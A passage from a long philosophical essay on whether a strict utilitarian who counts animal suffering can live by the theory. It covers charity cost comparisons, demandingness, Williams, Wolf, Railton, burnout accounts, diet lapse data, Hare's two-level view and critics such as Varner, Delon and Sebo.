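Suppose she is considering a $30 vegan dinner out. She could eat beans at home instead and send the money to the Humane League, a charity that presses food companies to keep their promises about how suppliers treat chickens. Animal Charity Evaluators' review, *The Humane League*, estimates that a dollar given to the charity helps about 11 laying hens through its work on cages, or about 46 meat chickens through its work on the Better Chicken Commitment. The review calls these figures highly uncertain. Mills and Sweeney (2025), writing for the charity, cite a lower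 figure of two hens spared from cages for each dollar spent on its cage-free campaigns.

The dinner therefore costs as much as helping 60 hens on the lowest figure, or 1,380 meat chickens on the highest. Most of these birds get better lives, not longer ones. By the earlier estimates, a meat chicken goes through the equivalent of 78 hours of suffering, measured in healthy human life, and the Better Chicken Commitment cuts that by about half. If every bird gets the full benefit, the dinner costs

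1,380 × 39 hours = 53,820 hours

or about six years of healthy human life. This is probably far too high, since the next dollar may do less than past dollars did and companies may break their promises. But if a very good dinner is worth three hours of healthy life, the estimate would have to be about 18,000 times too high before she could justify going. Even with Rethink Priorities' lowest figure for chickens, the cost is over 300 hours.

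Buying a cello, taking a holiday or watching an hour of television has to do more good than the best thing a person could have done for animals with the same money or time. A donor who cares more about deaths can support a charity that persuades canteens to buy less meat, and she faces the same comparison. Someone with a free evening faces it too, because they could work overtime and donate the pay.

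Critics argue that utilitarianism asks too much of people, which is called the demandingness objection. Most people think giving to charity is good but optional, and philosophers call such acts supererogatory. *The Demandingness Objection*, an article on utilitarianism.net, explains that a theory that always requires the best outcome has no room for such acts. A strict utilitarian who gives away half her income still acts wrongly if she could have done more good by giving 51%.

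A strict utilitarian may stop giving only when another dollar would hurt her and everyone who depends on her as much as it would help the animals. If a dollar really spares chickens thousands of hours of suffering, her own lost comforts will almost never justify stopping. She stops because giving more might leave her too poor, ill or miserable to keep earning and giving.

### Why counting animals raises the demand

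The objection that utilitarianism demands too much is usually made with examples about people. In the example on utilitarianism.net, the price of a meal out could buy several bednets, each of which protects two children from malaria for about two years. The meal is already hard to justify by that comparison. If animals count too, the diner must also consider what the money could do for them, and spend it where it would do the most good.

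Animals also make the demand less likely ever to end. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, Railton (1984) accepts that the theory is demanding, but argues that how much it demands depends on how bad the world is, what institutions exist and what other people do. If there is no organised disaster relief, a flood may oblige people all over the country to help. If there is a good public relief service, they will probably do more good by staying out of the way, so better institutions could give people back most of their free time.

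This could work for farmed animals too. If governments banned cages and enforced the ban, the Humane League would not need the diner's $30 to get hens out of them. An institution that looks after every mouse and frog is much harder to imagine. Mice would go hungry and owls would catch them even in a country with no poverty and no farms. Hills (2010), in *Utilitarianism, contractualism and demandingness*, argues that utilitarians have extremely stringent duties to wild animals, which makes the theory more demanding than people usually realise.

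Uncertainty about whether wild animals' lives are good may stop a strict utilitarian from intervening in them directly, but she still isn't free to rest, because she could pay for research into the question or help the chickens in the meantime.

### Whether a theory can ask too much

The most direct reply to the objection that utilitarianism asks too much is that a theory can be demanding and still be true. A diner's reluctance to skip a chicken dinner, for example, is not evidence that the dinner benefits her more than it harms the chickens.

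In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel (2007) argues that the objection cannot refute utilitarianism by itself. He imagines that Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Critics say that a theory which requires Joe to give up a kidney is too demanding. But a theory that lets him keep it leaves Sally with a larger cost, and critics don't complain that it demands too much of her. To treat the two cases differently, they must already believe that the costs a theory imposes matter more than the costs it allows people to suffer, which utilitarians deny. A theory that permits keeping hens in cages likewise leaves the hens with a large cost, though they can't put a complaint into words.

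Sobel's argument works against anyone who thinks demandingness refutes utilitarianism on its own, but it is less helpful to someone who already believes the theory and wants to know whether she can live by it. Joe may agree that Sally has more to lose and still be unable to give something up every day for forty years.

Defenders also point out that people accept great sacrifices in wartime, and that the stakes today are just as high, with hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty and billions of animals in factory farms. The comparison supports a large demand better than a permanent one, because soldiers get leave and most wars end. A 25-year-old who starts giving money to spare chickens can expect the need for it to be just as urgent when she is 80.

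Some utilitarians soften the theory instead. In a satisficing version, an act is acceptable if it does enough good. In a scalar version, acts are only better or worse, so giving 10% of one's income is better than giving 1%, but neither is right or wrong. Both versions are easier to live with, but they abandon the strict criterion.

A strict utilitarian can keep that criterion and still be gentle with people who fail to meet it. Blaming people is itself an act to be judged by its consequences, and blaming them for every dinner would probably discourage them from giving at all. So the diner acts wrongly, but her friends should not scold her for it. She should scold herself only if it makes her do more good, but guilt doesn't come and go according to whether it is useful.

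### Williams and the campaigner's convictions

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought the size of the sacrifice was not the main problem. In one of his examples, George is offered a job making weapons of mass destruction. If he refuses, his family will be poor, and someone else will take the job and do more harm. A utilitarian says George should accept.

Suppose, similarly, that a woman who has opposed animal experiments all her life can take over a laboratory that would use 500 rabbits a year under her and 1,000 under the other candidate. If she were a strict utilitarian, she would take the post unless she could do more good elsewhere. She would consider herself as responsible for the extra 500 rabbits that died each year if she refused as for any she killed herself. Williams called this doctrine negative responsibility.

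Williams objected to how a utilitarian reaches a decision, even when the decision is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, it is a misreading to think he wanted George to refuse. In a companion case, Jim can save a group of villagers by shooting one of them, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian was right about what Jim should do. George's opposition to weapons is part of what his life is about, but the calculation treats it as one preference among everybody's, and he has to drop it when the sum goes against it. Williams wrote that this makes a person "a channel between the input of everyone's projects, including his own", and the best total. He called it an attack on integrity, by which he meant wholeness rather than honesty.

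Williams anticipated that a utilitarian might offer to count the misery of giving up a conviction. On his view, once the woman at the laboratory treats her opposition to experiments as a discomfort to weigh against the rabbits, she has already stopped treating it as a conviction.

The problem remains even when a person's deepest commitment is to animals, because they can keep working on a project only while it does the most good. A campaigner may have worked for hens for twenty years and think of this as her life's work. If new estimates correctly show that shrimp charities do more good per dollar, and her skills transfer, she has to leave the hens. If the next estimates favour flies, she has to move again.

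Railton answers that people should be willing to examine even their deepest commitments. People often form these young, in a particular family, class or culture, and he thinks someone who never questions them lacks autonomy. This argument has some force in the case of animals. A rancher whose family has raised cattle for four generations may see that as what his life is about, but the cattle have an interest in whether he reconsiders. Williams thought impartial concern was one consideration among several, with no formula for comparing them. On his view, projects like the rancher's don't always take priority, and the rancher has to use his own judgment.

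### Wolf's case against moral saints

A person who accepted every sacrifice could still become someone no one would want to be. *Moral Saints* (Wolf, 1982) defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and Wolf says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. Someone who spends every hour raising money for the hungry has no time to read novels, play the oboe or play tennis. He can't justify elaborate cooking, because the same effort could always do more good elsewhere. He may be unable to enjoy a cynical joke, because he has to look for the best in people.

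Wolf considers two kinds of saint. The Loving Saint gives up his fishing trip gladly, which makes her wonder whether he ever really loved fishing. The Rational Saint loves fishing as much as anyone but never allows himself the trip, and she suspects him of self-hatred or a fear of damnation.

A utilitarian can reply that hobbies and jokes make people happy and so count in the total. Wolf agrees that a utilitarian would not want everyone to be a saint. But she points out that a well-rounded life brings one person and her neighbours very little happiness compared with the good that person could do for the sick and starving. The difference is even larger if the good she could do for chickens also counts.

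A better reply is that a utilitarian who allows herself some music may last longer and do more good. Wolf accepts this too, but objects that the utilitarian has to keep checking that the music does enough good to justify the time, and be ready to stop as soon as it doesn't. Wolf doubts that anyone can care deeply about something on those terms. Someone else might love roses for their beauty, but the utilitarian has to value them for what they add to the general happiness, and would swap them for anything that added more.

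Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies to the charge that saints are bland. He says that real saints have rarely been dull and that they fascinated almost everyone who met them, and he thinks there are joys that only saints can know. This is a good reply, but St Francis, whom Adams mentions, is weak evidence about people who calculate constantly, because he did not decide how to spend each hour by calculating what would do the most good.

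Wolf thinks that the morally best life need not be the best life to choose, and that people can have good reasons, not merely selfish ones, for falling short of it. She does not conclude that utilitarianism is false. Strict utilitarians cannot agree that there are good reasons to fall short, because their theory already counts every reason they think matters, including their own happiness.

### Railton's devoted husband

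Railton's reply to both critics starts from the difference between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. His example is Juan, who does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could help, Juan says that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and nobody could if everyone kept asking who had the greatest need. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out.

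Railton's example of a sophisticated consequentialist is Juan, a husband who wants his life to produce the most good he can but doesn't try to achieve this by calculating all the time. A husband who keeps thinking about the value of marriage may lose what makes it valuable. Juan doesn't have the general good in mind when he buys his wife, Linda, a present. He would change how he lives only if he came to believe he couldn't defend it morally.

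Railton then gives a harder version of the case, in which Juan and Linda live in different cities and meet every other week. One week she sounds low, so he makes an extra trip. He knows that he could stay at home and send the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and that this would do more good even after counting Linda's sadness. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly by taking the trip. But if Juan were someone who could have stayed at home, he would have been less devoted to Linda, and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and might have done less good over his whole life. If so, Juan should have the character he has, even though it leads him to act wrongly this time.

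This does answer Wolf, because Juan's love doesn't depend on his checking it. But whether the argument permits any particular attachment depends on facts that Railton can only suppose. Once animals count, Juan's marriage has to do more good to be justified. If the fare is $300, the same money could help 13,800 chickens, by the higher estimate from Animal Charity Evaluators. Juan may be able to become a slightly less devoted man, who visits Linda a little less often and donates the value of several fares a year to help chickens. Railton's argument would then favour becoming that man.

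Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that Railton locates the problem too narrowly in what Juan thinks about when he is with Linda. The nature of a relationship also depends on the conditions under which a person would end it, and Juan would end this one if it stopped being part of the best life he could lead. Railton had anticipated this objection and replied that most love has conditions. A wife may leave a husband who turns out to be cruel, and nobody says that she never loved him.

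Both kinds of love are conditional, but the wife leaves because of something her husband did, while Juan might have to leave Linda just because chickens had become cheaper to help. Linda might reasonably mind that possibility, even if it never happens.

### Three people who tried it

Juan is imaginary, but some real people have tried to justify how they spent every hour. One of them was an early organiser of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with money and time. He had read that about $800 would save a child's life, and he could raise that much in roughly the time it takes to watch a film. He concluded that watching a film made him a murderer. He worked 12 to 14 hours a day, weekends included, and gave up art, live music, old friends and phone calls to his mother.

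After a couple of years he began to tire, so he allowed himself some of these things again to keep working. He watched films and wished they would refresh him faster. When he danced by a lake in the morning, he wondered how to do it usefully. None of it restored him. His leisure was very close to the monitored hobby that Wolf had described about 35 years earlier. Eventually he lost the will to live, and for about three years he spent most of his time in bed. He feared treatments that might succeed, because if he recovered he would have to go back to work.

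He got better after deciding that nothing outside himself had imposed the obligation. He wanted to help others, but he also wanted music, friends and love, and he stopped judging these by how much they helped others. He still wants to do a great deal of good, but he is no longer a strict utilitarian because he has other aims besides increasing total welfare.

The second co-founded a legal charity that defends people who investigate factory farms. The activist spent their days reviewing footage of pigs and ducks in terrible conditions, was arrested several times at protests, and came to believe that anyone who worked less than they could was a moral failure. In the winter of 2023, after a painful breakup, the activist burned out and quit. Travelling round the world was wonderful at first, but after a few months it began to feel selfish. The activist has since returned to the same work and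 still accepts Singer's principle that we should prevent suffering when doing so requires little sacrifice, but no longer treats good works as a measure of personal worth.

The third was a student who looked into a full wardrobe one summer and wondered how many lives the money spent on the T-shirts could have saved. Every purchase began to feel like murder. A parent helped by arguing that without consumption there would be mass unemployment and nobody could donate anything. The argument is poor, since charities spend money and pay wages too, but it eased the student's guilt for years. The guilt had begun when the student's parents were separating, and it came back during another difficult period.

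None of these accounts isolates the effect of utilitarian reasoning. The organiser was also overworked and cut off from his old friends. The activist had watched a great deal of cruelty, had neglected friendships and had just lost a partner. The student's guilt rose and fell with troubles at home while the argument for donating stayed the same, which suggests the argument was not the only cause. Still, in each case the reasoning made rest a further reason for guilt, which overwork alone would not have done, and so took away the usual remedy.

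The accounts are also self-selected. People who break down and recover have a story to tell, while those who give steadily for thirty years and those who never recover rarely write about it. These three accounts can show how this way of living fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Informal counts also can't show whether utilitarian reasoning causes burnout. One person familiar with the movement recalled about twenty conversations about burnout over five years with effective altruists, mostly long-serving ones. Many said burnout had ruined at least a year of their lives, and the others all knew somebody it had happened to. But social workers complain of burnout too, and few of them are utilitarians. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, a researcher would have to follow utilitarian activists alongside activists who believe in animal rights, work the same hours, watch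 the same footage and have as many friends.

Another explanation is that people burn out when they feel responsible for something they have little power to change. If so, strict utilitarians are at special risk even if they keep regular hours. Negative responsibility makes each of them answerable for whatever suffering she could have prevented, and with about 24 billion chickens on farms, almost all of the suffering will remain however hard she works.

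### How many people give up a meatless diet

More people have tried to change what they eat than have tried to justify how they spend every hour, so there is more data on diets. In 2014, Faunalytics surveyed more than 11,000 American adults. About 2% were vegetarian or vegan and 10% used to be, so roughly five in six people who had ever taken up such a diet had given it up. About a third of the former vegetarians and vegans had lasted three months or less, and just over half a year or less. Vegans had lapsed less often than vegetarians.

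Social isolation seems to have been one reason people lapsed. Most of those who lapsed had not been involved in any vegetarian group, and 63% disliked the way their diet made them stand out. But the survey is weak evidence about utilitarians. Health was the only motive that a majority of the former vegetarians and vegans reported, and someone who gives up meat to lose weight has no reason to continue once the weight is gone. The figures also come from a single point in time. They include people who tried the diet briefly decades ago, and some current vegetarians will lapse later.

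A lapse matters less to a strict utilitarian than to someone who thinks that eating meat breaks a rule. Suppose a man who eats 30 chickens a year gives them up but goes back to his old diet after a year. He has spared 30 birds, assuming again that each purchase adds one to production. If he had instead halved his consumption for ten years, he would have spared 150. A utilitarian should choose the diet with the best expected total, allowing for the chance that she will abandon it, and for some people that diet will include some chicken.

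That conclusion is convenient for anyone who likes chicken. The man would do even better by giving up chicken for ten years, and he can't be sure whether he is one of the five in six until he tries.

### People who have kept going for decades

Some people do keep going. Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher, took an evening course that Singer taught in 1974 and campaigned for animals from then until his death in 1998. He helped end a series of experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History, and persuaded the cosmetics company Revlon to pay for research into alternatives to testing on rabbits' eyes. Later he turned to farmed animals, because there were so many more of them. Singer stopped eating meat in the early 1970s and has written, campaigned and donated ever since.

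These two men show that concern for the total can shape a life for decades without wrecking it, but not that anyone can meet the strict standard. According to *The Demandingness Objection*, nobody lives perfectly by utilitarianism, including utilitarian philosophers, and Singer has said that he could give more than he does. Neither man needed to recalculate for every meal or evening. Spira chose campaigns he thought he could win, then worked on each for months or years. If people burn out when they have responsibility without power, that habit may have protected him as well as making him effective.

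A strict utilitarian calculation has to include how long a person can keep giving. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives away 60% until she collapses after three years has given $90,000. If she gives 10% for forty years, she gives $200,000. So a strict utilitarian who knows she would collapse at 60% is right to spend some of her money on pleasures such as dinners and a cello.

But by the same arithmetic she should give 15% if she can stand it, which would bring the total to $300,000, and then consider 20%. She can't look up how much she can give without breaking down, so she has to guess. If she guesses too low, animals suffer for her comfort, and if she guesses too high, she may do to herself what the organiser did. She has to guess again whenever her health, income or family changes, and each time she has a reason to want a low answer.

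## Living by fixed rules and using the calculation only to check them

A donor who has to guess every year how much she can give, and who hopes for a low answer, might do better to set up a monthly payment of 15% of her income and reconsider it only when her circumstances change. In *Moral Conflicts*, Singer's mentor Hare (1978) argued that people should make most moral decisions in roughly this way. His two-level utilitarianism, which keeps calculation for choosing the rules and for deciding cases the rules can't settle, is the main utilitarian answer to the charge that nobody could live by the theory.

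### Why people calculate badly

Hare imagined two characters. The archangel knows everything relevant, thinks instantly and has no weaknesses, so he can work out the best act every time and needs no rules. The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think this way at all and has to learn rules from other people. Everyone else is somewhere in between. Hare called the archangel's thinking the critical level and the prole's the intuitive level.

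Ordinary people fall short of the archangel partly because they lack time and information. Someone who decided every case from scratch would be like an untrained driver working out at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. People also "cook" their calculations to suit themselves. A man who wants to lie his way out of trouble easily believes that the lie will help him a great deal and do others little harm, even when the indirect harm is much larger.

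A rule protects people from temptation only if they mind breaking it. Hare objected to the phrase "rules of thumb" because an engineer doesn't mind ignoring one. In one of his examples, he smuggles a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. He is sure he ought to lie to the border guards, but he still feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he didn't. Disgust can have a similar effect. Giubilini (2017), in *Why Vegetarians Should Be Prepared to Bend Their Own Rules*, remarks that vegetarians often come to find meat repulsive, which makes it easier to refuse it without exception.

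### How to choose a rule and when to break it

Hare compared choosing a moral rule to deciding whether always to wear a seat belt. Suppose that belts make injury less likely in 95% of severe collisions and more likely in 5%, such as when the car catches fire and an unbelted driver would have been thrown clear. Anyone who wants to avoid injury should still always wear one. Similarly, a person choosing a moral rule should weight its effects in each kind of case by how often that case occurs, so a philosopher's counterexample counts for very little if it almost never happens.

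The rule that would do the most good if everyone obeyed it may not be the best one to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of a rule that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. It might do more good than a flat ban if people applied it honestly, but a man who wants an affair will easily decide that his marriage is breaking up. In the same way, "buy meat only from farms where the animals live well" might suit a perfectly honest shopper but not one who trusts any label suggesting that the animals lived well.

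People should calculate when two rules conflict or when no rule covers their situation. For someone who keeps a cat, "do not buy meat" conflicts with "look after your cat", since cats generally cannot live on plants. In other cases, Hare declined to say when a person should override a rule. He thought it depended on how far she could trust herself, which she cannot learn from philosophy.

Hare's theory also gives utilitarians a better answer to the case of the doctor who could kill one patient to save five. Berkey (2012), in *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition*, a review of a book by the American philosopher Gary Varner, explains that if we stipulate all the consequences, Hare's view implies that the doctor should kill. But a real doctor could never know enough for it to be reasonable even to start calculating. This reasoning also applies to a doctor who expects to kill in secret, unlike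 the argument that killing patients spreads fear.

McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would have to calculate very frequently. The cat's owner can partly answer this objection by settling the conflict once and then living by the rule "buy meat only for the cat". But each exception makes a rule harder to remember and easier to stretch, and a rule with a dozen exceptions might protect her little better than no rule.

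### A rule against buying meat

Suppose there are 100 occasions a year on which a woman is tempted to buy a chicken. By the earlier estimates, an ordinary purchase causes suffering equivalent to 78 hours of healthy human life and gives her one extra hour of pleasure, so it does 77 hours of net harm. That is the result on 95 of the occasions. On the other five, buying the chicken would do 20 hours more good than harm, perhaps because her sick father will eat nothing else. (The 95, the five and the 20 hours are invented.)

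If she never buys meat, she misses five good purchases and so does 100 hours less good than an archangel would. Each bad purchase reduces the good she does by 77 hours. The rule is therefore better if deciding each time would lead her to make at least two bad purchases a year, even if she recognised every good one.

| How she decides | Bad purchases | Good purchases missed | Hours lost in a year |
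|---|---|---|---|
| As an archangel would | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the rule | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Case by case, with a few errors each way | 2 | 2 | 194 |
| Case by case, biased towards convenience | 10 | 0 | 770 |

It may seem that nobody could be biased enough to think an hour of pleasure outweighs 78 hours of suffering. But the 78 hours depend on several estimates, and she can shade each of them. Suppose she decides that chickens feel only a third as much as Rethink Priorities' median implies, which is roughly what the figure becomes if she gives up hedonism. She also decides that this farm is a third as bad as most, that her purchase adds only a third of a bird to production, and that the dinner is worth three hours to her instead of one. None of these judgments is absurd by itself, but together they give

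harm: 78 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3) = 2.9 hours

pleasure: 3 hours

and she buys the chicken.

The same example helps with an objection to Hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a mere rule of thumb "a paper shield against temptation". If the woman knows that her rule is only a means to good results, it is hard to see why she should keep it on a night when she believes that breaking it would do more good. One reason is that her belief is poor evidence. In the last row of the table, she thinks that buying chicken is right on 15 occasions and is correct on only five. If she acts on that belief, the average result is

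((5 × 20) − (10 × 77)) ÷ 15 = about −45 hours

so she should refuse the chicken even when she feels sure that tonight is an exception. She doesn't have to forget the theory to reach this conclusion. If there is an exception that she can recognise without trusting her own estimates, such as a doctor's instruction about her father's diet, she can write it into the rule.

The wording of the rule matters as well. Giubilini describes a host who forgets that a guest is vegetarian and serves her a pork chop. If the chop would otherwise go in the bin, eating it probably harms no pig. The guest could eat it under a rule against buying meat, but not under a rule against eating meat.

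The case for a firm rule is weaker when the stakes are small and the right answer varies, as may be true of grass-fed beef. Suppose that 60 of 100 purchases would each do five hours of harm and the other 40 would each do five hours of good. A person who never buys beef then forgoes 200 hours of good. A person who could recognise all 40 good purchases would do better by deciding each time, as long as she made fewer than 40 of the bad ones. At present, though, nobody can tell good purchases from bad ones that well, because the difference depends on mice and insects that no shopper can count.

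### Varner's three kinds of animal

Hare called himself a demi-vegetarian, meaning someone who eats little meat and is careful about what kind. *Demi-Vegetarianism* (2005), a blog post about the term, reports that he and his wife ate little or no meat at home, except when they had guests who they thought would dislike a vegetarian meal. They occasionally ate meat in restaurants that offered "no obvious alternative".

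Varner turned this position into rules for different animals. As Berkey explains, Varner calls beings who can tell the story of their own lives persons, and thinks only humans clearly qualify. Near-persons have a conscious sense of their own past and future. They include great apes, elephants, dolphins, whales and crows, and perhaps parrots, monkeys and rats. Other vertebrates, along with octopuses and their relatives, are "merely sentient", which means they can feel but lack this sense of time. Most farmed animals are in this group. Varner thinks the rules should be stricter for near-persons than for merely sentient animals, and strictest for persons. If rats are near-persons, people should be more reluctant to kill a rat than a hen, although many households would sooner kill the rat.

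Varner wants every society to adopt the rule "don't kill sentient animals unnecessarily". Berkey points out that the rule settles very little until someone specifies which killings are necessary. Varner condemns factory farming but not humane farming. He accepts at the critical level that new lives can make up for lost ones, for people as well as animals, so a farm that keeps breeding happy animals adds to total happiness. At the intuitive level, he wants rules that treat people as irreplaceable but let farmers kill and replace merely sentient animals.

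His most ambitious example is the Buffalo Commons, a proposal to bring huge herds of bison back to the American Great Plains. Ranchers would kill selected animals where they graze, with as little pain and disturbance to the herd as possible. For now, he thinks there is a reasonable case for eating small amounts of meat from cattle that graze over large areas. Delon (2020), in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, notes that Varner stops short of fully endorsing meat grown from cells, partly because it would mean fewer animals and so perhaps less happiness.

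Delon first objects that Varner has chosen the wrong rule, even if Varner's utilitarianism is correct. In a 2015 study by Rothgerber, people who ate only meat that met their ethical standards were more likely than vegetarians to break their own diets, and felt less guilty when they did. A diet that allows some meat requires finer distinctions than vegetarianism and leaves more room for excuses. Singer suggested for a similar reason that a simple principle against killing animals for food might best teach people to respect them.

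Varner replied that Singer's suggestion is hard to reconcile with his defence of euthanasia, in which Singer trusts people to keep a sharp distinction between terminally ill patients and everyone else. If they can do that, perhaps they can also keep a distinction between bison and battery hens. But people have more incentive to blur the second distinction, because anyone who likes chicken gets a cheaper meal by doing so, while few people gain anything by blurring the first.

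### Respecting an animal while regarding it as replaceable

Delon builds his main objection on Bernard Williams's criticism of Hare. Hare treated moral dispositions as devices for producing good results. Williams replied that they are also ways of seeing things. Someone with a disposition to be loyal sees her friend as mattering in himself, and the disposition works only because she sees him that way. When she steps back and regards her loyalty as a device for raising total welfare, she no longer sees him as a loyal friend would. Williams thought she could return from the second view to the first, but could not hold both for long once she reflected on them.

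A rancher who followed Varner would have to respect each bison for its own sake, while believing that killing one is fine because another will take its place. Delon doubts that many people can do both. In one experiment he cites, psychologists gave some participants dried beef and others dried nuts, and the beef group rated cows as having less of a mind and a lower moral status. In another, people thought tree kangaroos were less able to feel when the researchers classed the animals as food. A rule that lets people eat animals may therefore weaken the respect it was supposed to include. Varner himself accepts that nobody can love a pet while thinking of it as replaceable.

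Hare compared himself to a commander who, during a battle, can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles of war. The comparison does not answer Williams's point, because a commander openly treats tactics as a means to victory, whereas the rancher is supposed to value the bison for itself.

The philosopher Dale Miller gives a more convincing answer. People can alternate between the two views instead of holding both at once, and ordinary feelings such as resentment soon return after a spell of detached thought. The rancher could spend one evening a year considering whether ranching does more good than harm, and care for her herd the rest of the time. Delon grants that such feelings are resilient and that some ranchers might manage this. He is more doubtful about shoppers, who have no relationship with the animals and know them only as goods.

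A rancher can alternate between respecting an animal and regarding it as replaceable until both views apply to the same decision. Suppose a bison breaks its leg, and treating it would cost $2,000, while raising another would cost $1,000. If she respects this bison as she would a pet, she has a reason to pay for the treatment. If she regards it as replaceable, she should kill it painlessly and raise another. Varner can answer that by respect he means only giving an animal's interests direct consideration, and that a painless death is compatible with this. His position is then consistent, but he has given up much of what people usually mean by respect.

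None of this counts against a rule not to buy meat. A person who follows that rule can respect chickens all year, and when she calculates how much harm buying meat would do, the result supports the way she already treats them. Delon thinks that two-level utilitarianism supports alternatives to farming animals, and that Varner drew the wrong lesson from it. He does not conclude that the theory fails.

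### Different rules for people, mice and ants

Varner's rules protect people much more firmly than they protect farmed animals. Sebo (2022), in *Kantianism for humans, utilitarianism for nonhumans*, argues that a single theory can support such a difference, because someone who accepts one view of what makes acts right may still need several sets of rules for everyday life. Nozick's slogan could then be roughly correct as practical advice, even if it is wrong as a theory.

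People can make agreements, understand laws and usually deal with each other as individuals. Individual ants probably have much weaker interests than people, and nobody can get to know them one by one, but the combined interests of a large population of ants may be great. Sebo therefore thinks that rules about people should look mostly like rights, while rules about ants should aim mostly at total welfare. Mice fall somewhere in between. A person who holds a theory of rights could arrive at similar rules, as long as the theory lets a large enough benefit override a right.

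For Sebo, the differences between species come in degrees and circumstances also matter, so a mouse that shares someone's home may be owed more individual protection than mice affected by a public policy. He doesn't give people absolute priority. He suggests saving one person rather than ten mice, but thinks there may be reason to save a million mice rather than one person. Even if someone may save a person and let a million mice die, it doesn't follow that she may kill a million mice to save a person. He concludes that harming billions of animals a year for food and research is wrong, so his version gives animals far more protection than Nozick's slogan seems to. If people built institutions that reduced conflict with other species, he would extend rights-like rules to more species.

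Tomasik also finds the slogan useful, but on Reducing Suffering he gives less weight to firm rules about animals. He thinks some reasons for such rules apply mainly among people, including the fear caused by news of a killing, the value of keeping promises, the risk of retaliation, and the loss of trust in those who cheat. He allows partial exceptions, since animals that see a slaughter may be frightened and betraying a pet dog may do lasting damage.

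Tomasik thinks only two reasons for firm rules clearly apply to animals. The rules guard against serious miscalculation, and they stop people from doing what suits them and calling it the greater good. Reducing Suffering treats both reasons as important, but less so than those that apply only among people. Tomasik is therefore willing to calculate about animals where he would follow a rule about humans. For example, he supports clearing some wild habitats, for the same reason he thinks farming may reduce suffering.

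But the two remaining reasons may be stronger for animals than for people. If a doctor wrongly kills a patient, the family may demand an investigation, whereas hardly anyone checks whether a farmer has overestimated how contented his hens were. The person doing the calculation also often gains if the result supports killing the animal. In the chicken example, these two reasons were enough for the rule to do 670 hours better than biased calculation, even though nothing in the example depended on fear or trust among chickens.

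They also apply to clearing habitats. The deaths are certain, the benefit depends on whether most wild animals have bad lives, and anyone who wants the land has a motive to believe they do. That seems a good reason for a rule against clearing land for the animals' own good. Tomasik would answer that animals also suffer if the land is left alone. This is a fair reply, because a rule that guards against errors in one direction allows errors in the other. Those errors are small for the woman who never buys chicken, but a rule against clearing land could allow as much suffering as it prevents.

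A strict utilitarian therefore has good reason to follow a firm rule when making a wrong exception is much worse than missing a justified one and she stands to gain from making exceptions, as with buying factory-farmed meat. She has more reason to calculate when errors in either direction are about equally bad and she gains nothing from either answer, as when a conservation officer chooses between two ways of removing rats from an island.

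### Whether someone who follows rules still lives by the calculation

A person who follows Hare may spend only a few hours a year adding up harms and benefits. She could behave just like someone who thinks that eating animals is wrong whatever the consequences. But the utilitarian would have to drop her rule if good evidence showed that buying chicken did no harm. If she would keep the rule anyway, she is no longer living by the calculation.

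A woman who never buys chicken will sometimes act wrongly by keeping to her rule, like the householder who never uses poison. Hare held that the right act is the one the archangel would choose, while the rational act is, roughly, the one most likely to be right. On the invented figures, she decides rationally on all 100 occasions but acts wrongly on five of them. She still accepts the strict criterion but no longer tries to meet it every time.

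If a theory advises people not to use it, whether it fails depends on how far that advice goes. Sebo notes that many consequentialists think people ought to burn every book by Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick and teach a different theory if that would do the most good. Utilitarianism might still be true, but nobody could then live by it or use it to notice that a rule had stopped working. Hare did not go nearly that far. He thought people could not all be proles (people who only follow rules) all the time, because somebody has to choose the rules.

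That choice raises most of the earlier difficulties again. To decide between no meat and a little meat from good farms, a strict utilitarian needs to know how much chickens and cattle feel, how much her purchases affect production, and whether a new animal's life makes up for the death of another. She may also be biased, since Varner's case for grazing cattle appeals to people who like beef. But she can choose the rule when she isn't hungry and ask a friend who disagrees with her to check the figures.

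## What critics say the arithmetic leaves out

Critics say that even when a strict utilitarian's arithmetic is correct, it omits her relationships with particular animals, the regard she should have for a fellow creature, the institutions that make killing routine, and whatever she should still feel or do after a killing she had good reason to carry out.

A utilitarian can nearly always justify things like loyalty by their effects. Dogs with loyal owners live better, for instance, so loyalty increases total welfare. But that explains only why it is good for people to be loyal, not why a particular woman owes something to her dog. She would probably say she pays his vet's bill because she owes it to him.

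### One old dog or thirty strangers' dogs

Suppose a woman's old dog needs an operation that costs $3,000 and would give him one more good year. A charity could use the same money to treat 30 strangers' dogs, each of which would gain two good years. The gains are

her own dog: 1 year

the strangers' dogs: 30 × 2 = 60 years

A strict utilitarian adds the woman's grief to the first line, but that grief would have to be as bad as losing 59 good years of a dog's life to make the two lines equal. So she gives the money to the charity and asks the vet to put her dog down.

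Care ethicists think she has misunderstood her situation. Care ethics is a branch of feminist philosophy that puts looking after those who depend on us at the centre of morality. Its supporters think we should attend with sympathy to the individual in front of us and act to meet that individual's needs. If she attends to her dog in this way, she sees that he depends on her because she took him in, and that nobody else will look after him. She needn't believe that his year is worth more than 60 years of other dogs' lives. In their view, she can't weigh her responsibility for him against those years because it isn't a quantity.

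Several essays in *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (Adams, Crary and Gruen 2023) defend choices like hers against effective altruism. (This Adams is Carol J. Adams, a feminist writer on animals.) One contributor approves of spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a companion pig. Another would have taken a goat named Fred into a sanctuary "in a second", although his care would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. At the Humane League's lower figure of two hens per dollar, Esther's $600,000 could have spared 1.2 million hens from cages.

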